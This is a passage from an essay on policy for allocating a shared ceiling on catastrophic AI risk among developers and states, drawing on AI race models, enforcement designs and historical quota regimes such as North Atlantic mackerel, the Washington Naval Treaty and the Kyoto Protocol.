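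The collapse occurs because a player gains less from buying chips when the threshold is uncertain. If the others buy 135 chips towards a known threshold of 150, the last player can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. With an uncertain threshold, each chip between 100 and 200 only lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays the buyer €0.05. A €1 chip is therefore worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

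By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip would be worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds were narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that cooperation depends sharply on whether uncertainty is above or below such a dividing line. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, according to the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

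Crossing a risk ceiling has no consequence by itself, because the ceiling is only a number the parties chose. If the ceiling is 1 percent, a developer that raises the total from 1 to 1.2 percent adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the same amount as raising it from 0.8 to 1. The parties therefore have the same incentives as the players who faced the spinning wheel. The ceiling can work as a known threshold only if the parties attach a consequence to crossing it, such as an automatic loss of access to chips.

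### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of these incentives in AI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

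If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

The table gives results for μ = 1, along with those for teams that know everyone's capability.

| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
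| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. Surprisingly, so does more information about rivals' progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports inspections, whereas Armstrong's seems to count against them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose once. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing chance of a disaster that ends their profits. When firms can hide their progress for a while, one can build a larger lead before the other reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. This model seems more relevant to a risk budget, which would last for years. Inspectors would need to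 see the systems that developers use internally, not only those they release.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms only race when the danger is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and do not both race forever when it is high. A simple case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when both advance at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. If running ahead of it carries a constant risk, the firms earn more by pacing themselves together than by racing together only when that risk exceeds

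(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year.

A ceiling of 1 percent over ten years allows about 0.1 percent a year. At that level, firms that cared only about profit would not even want the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would hold back sooner. But self-interest discourages very high risks much more than it discourages the last few percentage points, so a budget that lowered the risk would also weaken the fear that helped to enforce it.

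Laboratory races support the same conclusion. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1 at a cost, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds. The leader wins a prize but may then suffer a setback, which is more likely the more unsafe steps it took. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares companies that always play safe with companies that never do. The only stable outcome is for both to play unsafe if constant unsafe play carries less than a 51.5 percent chance of a setback, and for both to play safe if that chance is above 92.1 percent. These thresholds are very high even though the winner bears the whole setback, whereas in a real AI catastrophe it would bear only a small part of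 the harm.

### Clauses that follow a rival down

Some developers' safety policies let them respond when a competitor takes more risk. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements in that case, and Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a careful company that stays strict may prevent little extra harm and lose customers and influence it could use to make the industry safer. Under pressure, the company might also break a promise to hold back in all circumstances, and outsiders are better off knowing that in advance.

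In a shared budget, though, the clauses let the other developers exceed their shares once one does. Suppose one of the five raises its risk from 0.2 to 0.4 points. The others follow, but keep their safeguards somewhat stronger and stop at 0.3 points each. The total is now 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.6 percent, with 0.2 points added by the first developer and 0.4 by its rivals. Each rival could truthfully say that its own 0.1 points made little difference to a total that was already over the ceiling. American scientists made the same argument in 1967 for matching a fraction of the Soviet Union's risk to Mars.

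A defender could answer that the clauses work as a deterrent, but they do so only if the first developer expects all four rivals to follow. It then expects to lose $12 billion from the extra 0.6 points and gain only $10 billion. The threat is credible if half the extra risk brings half the extra profit, because each rival then gains $3 billion by following. If only three follow, the first developer breaks even, and if only two do, it profits. Because the clauses state only what a company "may" do, they give the first developer little reason to expect all four to follow.

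Rivals who gain from retaliating are also harder to trust, because each would benefit from concluding that another had cheated. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that each of four compliant rivals has exceeded its share, and these errors are independent, it will find at least one false excuse to retaliate 34 percent of the time. An agreement could reduce this danger by letting only a joint body declare violations and choosing penalties that don't require anyone to take more risk.

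### Verification and a coalition of the leaders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for enforcement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their treaty would halt progress in frontier AI instead of dividing a permitted risk, but enforcing a risk budget would require many of the same measures.

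Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and each keep the right to check the other independently. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the figure in South Korean law, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. To find hidden chips, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The treaty would also restrict algorithm research, because better algorithms could make the computing limits useless.

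In the payoff example, a cheating developer gains $6 billion after allowing for its own share of the danger. If inspectors discover cheating half the time, but only afterwards, the penalty must exceed $12 billion to deter it. If they discover it early enough to stop the work before it brings any profit or danger, the penalty need only exceed $6 billion. At an 80 percent detection rate, these thresholds fall to $7.5 billion for late detection and $1.5 billion for early detection. Early detection therefore allows a smaller penalty, but without any penalty a developer would lose nothing by trying to cheat.

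Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse to join. Otherwise, outsiders could catch up. They estimate that a Chinese company would close the gap about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years without wider enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. For example, if exclusion from the chip trade costs an outsider $7 billion and cheating earns it $6 billion, it will join as long as it expects the others to join. But Barrett warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

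The plan is hardest to enforce against its two leaders, the United States and China. A coalition can sanction a small state, but only China could do much to punish the United States, and only the United States could do much to punish China. The United States has already used part of its leverage by limiting China's access to advanced chips, so it might get more by offering to relax those limits than by threatening to tighten them.

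States could also use force to uphold a limit. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a world in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that goes too far. This would remove the gain from cheating without a treaty. It requires projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to monitor and damage, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. A war between nuclear powers could easily kill more people than the breach that led to it.

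### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

Companies might also police one another if they shared liability for catastrophes. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe in full. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that. Friedman would make the other frontier companies cover what the responsible company could not pay, in proportion to their riskiness, which officials would estimate from figures such as computing power and revenue. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails.

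Suppose the extra 0.2 points of risk come from a disaster that would cause $10 trillion of damage to the public but leave rival developers untouched. The company responsible can pay only $2 trillion. Its four rivals would lose nothing and have no reason to interfere unless they shared liability for the remaining $8 trillion. Each would then owe $2 trillion if the disaster happened, so the extra risk would give each an expected loss of $4 billion. Their combined expected loss of $16 billion would justify audits, shared safety tools and a mutual insurance fund that charges careless members more.

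But the cheater's incentive hardly changes. The cheater could still lose $2 trillion, and it expects a net gain of $6 billion unless its rivals can intervene. Friedman would therefore allow safety agreements between companies that competition law might otherwise forbid. The rivals would normally pay only after the company responsible had run out of money, so that companies don't take more risk because others will share the cost.

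Companies also can't pay more than they are worth. Five companies worth $2 trillion each could pay at most $10 trillion, less than the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone. A law of this kind could bind companies within one country or a group of friendly countries, but the Chinese and American governments would be very unlikely to agree to pay for each other's disasters.

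### Paying a party to stay within its share

When the fifth developer cheats, it makes a net gain of $6 billion, and the four compliant developers lose $4 billion each, or $16 billion in total. The four could therefore pay the fifth to comply. If each contributes $1.75 billion, the fifth receives $7 billion, which is more than it would gain by cheating, and each of the four avoids the $4 billion loss.

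They would still have to agree on who pays. If one of the four refuses, the other three can each pay $2.33 billion and still come out ahead, so each would prefer to be the one that refuses. Barrett's study for the FAO found the same difficulty among rich countries that paid poorer ones to protect wildlife. When the benefit of paying was large compared with what each country would do alone, only a few countries could sustain full cooperation. Payments also reward threats, because a developer that never meant to exceed its share could claim that it had planned to, and every other developer could then ask to be paid as well.

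If all five demand $7 billion, each pays out as much as it receives, so the payments amount to a deposit. An explicit deposit may be a better design. Each party would pay it at the start and get it back at the end of the period if inspectors found no violation. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $12 billion, the same as the fine, but nobody would have to collect it from an unwilling offender.

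Payments and penalties can also work together. Barrett argues in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that a deal to keep India from burning coal would have needed both an offer to cover the extra cost of cleaner energy and a punishment for refusing, like the trade barrier in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For AI, access to the technology may be a better incentive than cash. If a leading state guarantees its rivals the use of its AI models, they lose less by coming second. This reduces the pressure to race in both Armstrong's and Roussel's models, whereas cash leaves the prize for winning as large as before. The leader would give up part of its advantage and would have to trust that its rivals couldn't use the AI models to build dangerous systems of their own.

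## How agreed quotas between states have fared

States have divided real totals among themselves, and these cases give more direct evidence of how they behave than models and laboratory games do. Countries around the Northeast Atlantic have argued for almost two decades over shares of the mackerel catch. In 1922 the main naval powers fixed a battleship ratio that lasted 14 years. In 1997 industrialised countries divided up their greenhouse gas emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, and governments later replaced those shares with voluntary pledges.

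### Northeast Atlantic mackerel

Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends a total mackerel catch for the following year. The EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland fish the stock as coastal states, and Russia fishes it mostly in international waters. In most recent years the coastal states agreed on a total in line with the advice. Each then set its own quota at the share it thought it deserved, and the quotas added up to more than the total. Their combined catches are generally well above the advice, according to *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026).

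The dispute worsened when mackerel spread north and west. Iceland caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 159,000 in 2011, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,000 to 122,000 tonnes in two years, and Greenland's rose from almost nothing in 2011 to 79,000 tonnes in 2014. Iceland and the Faroe Islands argued that shares should change as the fish moved. The EU and Norway relied more on their long record of fishing, a form of grandfathering. Neither side cut its quota enough to make room for the other.

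| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
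| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | – | about 400 (expected) | 129% |

ICES puts the average excess since 2010 at 39 percent. From 2016 to 2025, the fleets took about 2.4 million tonnes more than scientists had advised. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to 2.7 million tonnes, below the 3.1 million that ICES treats as the minimum for healthy reproduction. Overfishing contributed to the decline, as did the small number of young fish joining the stock in recent years. ICES cut its recommended catch for 2026 by 70 percent, and calculated that even with no fishing, the stock would have a 39 percent chance of still being below the minimum in 2027.

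The collapse in the advised catch helped produce a wider deal. Norway, the UK and the Faroe Islands already had a three-way agreement from June 2024 (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). In December 2025 Iceland joined them in a new one (UK government, *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations*, 2025). After transfers between them, the UK gets 30.55 percent of the total, Norway 26.4, the Faroe Islands 12 and Iceland 10.5. The shares apply through 2028, after which a party can leave with 12 months' notice.

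The four parties also set a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71 percent more than ICES had advised. ICES had included that figure among its options and estimated a 57 percent chance that the stock would be below the limit in 2027, compared with 50 percent for the advised catch. The EU had asked the other members of the regional fisheries commission to follow the advice, but most refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. The EU did not accept the new total and set itself a provisional quota, as the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025) explains.

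The four shares add up to 79.45 percent of the total. World Fishing reported that the EU fishing industry complained the rest was too small to cover what it considers the EU's share, and that the four governments expected fishing by all six coastal states to reach about 107.5 percent of the total, down from almost 118 percent without the deal. Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, another 22.5 percent, bringing the sum to 130 percent of a total that was already far above the advice.

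In August 2026 the other members of the commission tried to force Russia to cut its catch. They capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred their own vessels from refuelling boats that exceeded the cap or taking fish from them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Russian boats used to catch about 90 percent of their mackerel in those waters, so the cap could matter a great deal if Russia can't find other ships to supply its boats.

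Even an incomplete deal seems to have helped. Norway's marine research institute expects the 2026 mackerel catch to be about half that of 2025 (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). A fair number of young fish also joined the spawning stock, which has risen to 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit. ICES doubled its advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. That is still 11 percent below the actual catch (NewsIreland.EU, *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch*, 2026), and it carries a 33 percent risk that the stock will be below the limit again in 2028. In October the head of a Scottish industry group said that a deal among all the coastal states remained essential (Strong, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, 2026).

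### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap nearly 1.9 million tons of warships, some of them unfinished. The treaty of February 1922 stopped most new construction for ten years and limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers.

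| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, including ships under construction, an allocation rule known as grandfathering. Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60 because they believed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times as large at 60 percent.

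Japan accepted 60 percent partly because its navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget and the United States could easily have outbuilt it in an unlimited race. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight far from its main bases, which made the ratio less dangerous to Japan. American codebreakers had also read messages from Tokyo, so the American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent.

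The parties largely kept to the battleship limits, but competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a navy could have, and navies soon began building cruisers up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruiser limits. Japan designed a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay below 10,000 tons, where the carrier limits began.

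The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed these gaps but still exempted warships under 600 tons, so competition moved to smaller vessels. Japan fitted heavy weapons to torpedo boats of about that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing most of its crew. A limit on one measure of an AI model could similarly shift competition to what the limit doesn't cover, as Kaplan warned about pretraining loss.

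The London treaty gave Japan equality with the United States in submarines and about 70 percent of American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, but kept it near 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Japanese officers who opposed the limits found this humiliating, and a nationalist gunman fatally wounded the prime minister who had supported the treaty. The opponents gained control of the navy after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. For years the United States had built much less than the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the agreed ratio implied, but in March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the full limits. Japan demanded the same upper limit for every major navy, Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

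The limits expired at the end of 1936. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and the following year Japan started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each industrialised country received an assigned amount of greenhouse gas for the years 2008 to 2012:

assigned amount = 5 × emissions in the base year, usually 1990 × percentage target.

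Negotiators started from past emissions and then bargained over the percentages.

| | Target, as a percentage of base-year emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU (15 members) | 92% | Met |
| United States | 93% | Never ratified |
| Japan | 94% | Met, with purchased credits |
| Canada | 94% | Withdrew |
| Russia | 100% | Large surplus |
| Ukraine | 100% | Large surplus |
| Australia | 108% | Met |

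The EU then divided its joint target among its members. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent, while Portugal could raise its own by 27 percent. An AI agreement could likewise give a group of states one share and let them divide it.

Russia and Ukraine had a surplus because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ukraine emitted about 920 million tonnes in 1990, so its target allowed it 4.6 billion tonnes over the five years. It emitted about 2 billion, leaving 2.6 billion unused. Russia's surplus was more than twice as large. Both countries could sell their surplus, which critics called "hot air", without any new effort to cut emissions. Negotiators had known about much of the collapse when they chose the targets, but generous allowances helped persuade the two countries to join.

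The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997, before negotiators finished the text, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. It could take effect only if its members had produced at least 55 percent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent and Russia 17, so once the United States refused, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU backed its application to join the World Trade Organization.

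Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions kept rising. It was on course to exceed its limit by about 700 million tonnes over the protocol's first five-year period, and its government estimated that buying enough credits to cover the excess would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Under Kyoto's rules, a country lost 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period for every tonne it emitted over its limit. This penalty only mattered to countries that accepted an allowance for the next period. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later.

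All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their first targets on paper, some by buying permits or credits. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by around half between 1990 and 2012, largely because China had no limit and roughly quadrupled its emissions. A second round of targets covered only about 15 percent of world emissions and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

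The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a common goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to keep it to 1.5°C, and let every country choose its own pledge. Nearly every country joined, which had not happened under Kyoto's assigned shares. But the pledges together allow too much emission, just as the mackerel quotas together allow too much fishing. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. If they carried these out in full, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent below their 2025 level, according to the UN assessment reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A path that exceeds 1.5°C by as little as possible and returns to it by 2100 requires a 45 percent cut. Under the pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year above that path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C.

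Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* reports from the same assessment that the world could still warm by 2.6°C by 2100 even if states fully deliver their latest pledges. Climate Action Tracker projects the same figure from targets for 2030 and 2035, and 2.7°C from current policies. The UN assessment also finds that climate policies have reduced emissions, so pledges can help even when they are insufficient. However, states can easily abandon them. The US departure from the agreement in January 2026 cancelled about 0.1°C of the expected progress, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025).

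Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement add up to too little to meet its temperature goal, but nobody can say which country's pledge is responsible for the gap, because the governments never agreed on what each should contribute. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, Canada had an agreed target, and everyone could see that the country would miss it. If states adopted a ceiling on AI risk but let each government or company set its own limit, all of them could stay within their limits while the total risk exceeded the ceiling.

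### How many parties have to agree

| | Mackerel | Battleships | Kyoto | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with agreed shares | 4 of 6 coastal states | 5 | About 37 countries | Perhaps 2 leaders, plus others |
| What inspectors can count | Landed fish | Ships | Mostly fuel burned | Computing, but not risk |
| Newcomers or outsiders | Iceland, Greenland, Russia | Germany | China, India | Likely within a few years |
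| Form of the shares | Percentage of a yearly total | Fixed tonnage | Fixed tonnes | Undecided |

Small groups have done better in fisheries too. Norway and Russia agreed on their 2027 cod and haddock quotas in the Barents Sea despite serious conflicts over fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). The commission that manages Atlantic tuna has more than 50 members. In November they again failed to divide the yellowfin catch, although fleets had exceeded the agreed total for 12 years (Bylett, 2026, *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). Norway and Russia have also managed their cod together since the 1970s, so the two cases differ in more than the number of parties.

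AI would currently do fairly well on this measure, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers. Two parties could agree on a division much faster than the six that fish for mackerel. But a small group is only useful if it creates nearly all of the risk. Russia's mackerel quota added 22.5 percent to the planned catch, which was harmful but limited. If the ceiling on AI risk were 1 percent, a single developer outside the agreement could create 2 percentage points of risk, and the members could not bring the total below the ceiling however much they cut their own.

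### Whether others can see a breach

Battleships were about as easy to monitor as weapons can be, because they took years to build and a foreign naval attaché could count them in harbour. A ship's exact weight was harder to establish. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. So did the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, as British officials discovered when it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936. The treaty had no inspectors who could have checked sooner.

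Fish catches are harder to monitor. ICES gives mackerel catch figures from before 2000 little weight in its calculations because it suspects considerable underreporting. According to Strong, electronic monitoring will be mandatory from 2027 on vessels fishing for mackerel and similar species in UK waters.

In all three cases, though, the most damaging breaches were open. Governments announced their mackerel quotas, which anyone could add up, Japan gave formal notice, and Canada published its emissions. Better monitoring would have changed little, because the other parties already knew about the breaches and weren't willing or able to stop them. The Russian mackerel cap is an exception, since the commission's members could deny Russian boats fuel and transport. Control over advanced chips could give states similar leverage over an AI developer.

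Breaches of an AI risk quota would be harder to see than breaches of any of the three agreements, because skipped safety tests are easy to hide and risk estimates easy to dispute. Canada couldn't plausibly deny that it had exceeded its allowance, but a state accused of creating 0.4 points of AI risk could produce experts who put the figure at 0.1.

### Newcomers and shifts in power

The mackerel agreement gives newcomers a reason to expand before they negotiate. Iceland refused earlier offers, kept fishing, and took 10 percent of the catch in 2024. Its net share under the new agreement is 10.5 percent, in part because the four governments consider where the fish now live when setting shares. Even so, staying outside an agreement for years did little visible harm to Iceland's claim. A new AI power could reasonably conclude that it should build several frontier models first and ask for a share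 afterwards.

A reserve for newcomers would reduce this problem, as it did when COSPAR set aside 12 percent of the allowed risk of contaminating Mars for other nations. The naval powers had no such reserve. In 1935 Britain made a separate deal that let Germany build up to 35 percent of British tonnage, which added a new fleet without reducing the other powers' quotas. If states did the same with a risk budget, each newcomer would raise the total risk.

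Existing shares also come under strain when the balance between the original members changes. The naval ratio was based on relative strength in 1921, and Japan's leaders came to see it as a permanent mark of inferiority. Kyoto kept a 1992 list of industrialised countries, although China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. Both agreements became outdated over a decade or so, while the lead in AI could change within a year or two. A risk budget would therefore need regular reviews, even though each review might set off a rush to expand.

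An advanced AI model can speed up the research that produces its successor, whereas a battleship didn't help a country build its next one. Using a share of an AI limit can therefore change the balance of power. A state with a smaller share might fall further behind every year and have more reason to leave the agreement. Notice periods would also protect the other states less. Two years' notice gave Britain and the United States time to order new battleships before the limits expired. In AI, a state that gave two years' notice could prepare a new generation of systems while its rivals were still bound by the limits.

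### Fixed amounts and percentages

A share can be a fixed amount, such as 315,000 tons of battleships, or a percentage of a total that changes. Percentages are easier to keep when the total has to fall. If three states hold 40, 40 and 20 percent of a 1 percent ceiling, and they halve the ceiling because of new evidence, their shares fall automatically from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With fixed amounts, the shares would still add up to 1 percent, twice the new ceiling, until the states negotiated three separate cuts.

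The naval powers had fixed tonnages but thought in ratios, which made it easier to lower the total later without reopening the argument about its division. In 1930 the three largest navies agreed to scrap nine more capital ships, leaving the United States with 15, Britain with 15 and Japan with 9, an exact 5:5:3 ratio. Kyoto's fixed amounts made allowances harder to reduce in Russia and Ukraine, which kept them in full after their emissions had collapsed.

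But percentage shares give every party a reason to support a higher total. The four governments set the mackerel total at 299,010 tonnes instead of the advised 174,357, which gave the UK, with its 30.55 percent share, about 38,000 more tonnes. Their agreement settled how to divide the catch among themselves but left the total to be negotiated every year. An AI agreement with percentage shares would be safer if a simple majority of the parties could lower the ceiling but raising it required everyone's consent.

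The advised mackerel catch changes as the stock grows and shrinks, whereas states choose a risk ceiling. The amount of risk left for members to divide would still change, however. If an outsider created 0.3 percentage points of risk under a 1 percent ceiling, members could divide only 0.7 points, and percentage shares would spread that loss among them. Percentage shares would not help if a common type of model turned out to be more dangerous than everyone had thought, because each state's share would then cover fewer of those models.

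Sudden cuts are hard for any industry, so the four mackerel states have asked ICES to test a rule under which the total quota could fall by at most 20 percent or rise by at most 25 percent each year. Even with the largest cut allowed every year, an AI ceiling under the same rule would take four years to fall by half. The mackerel proposal would suspend the rule whenever the stock was at or below a set danger level, and would suspend saving and borrowing of quota between years when the stock was below that level. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, because developers would push hardest for gradual cuts when new evidence showed that their systems were unusually dangerous.
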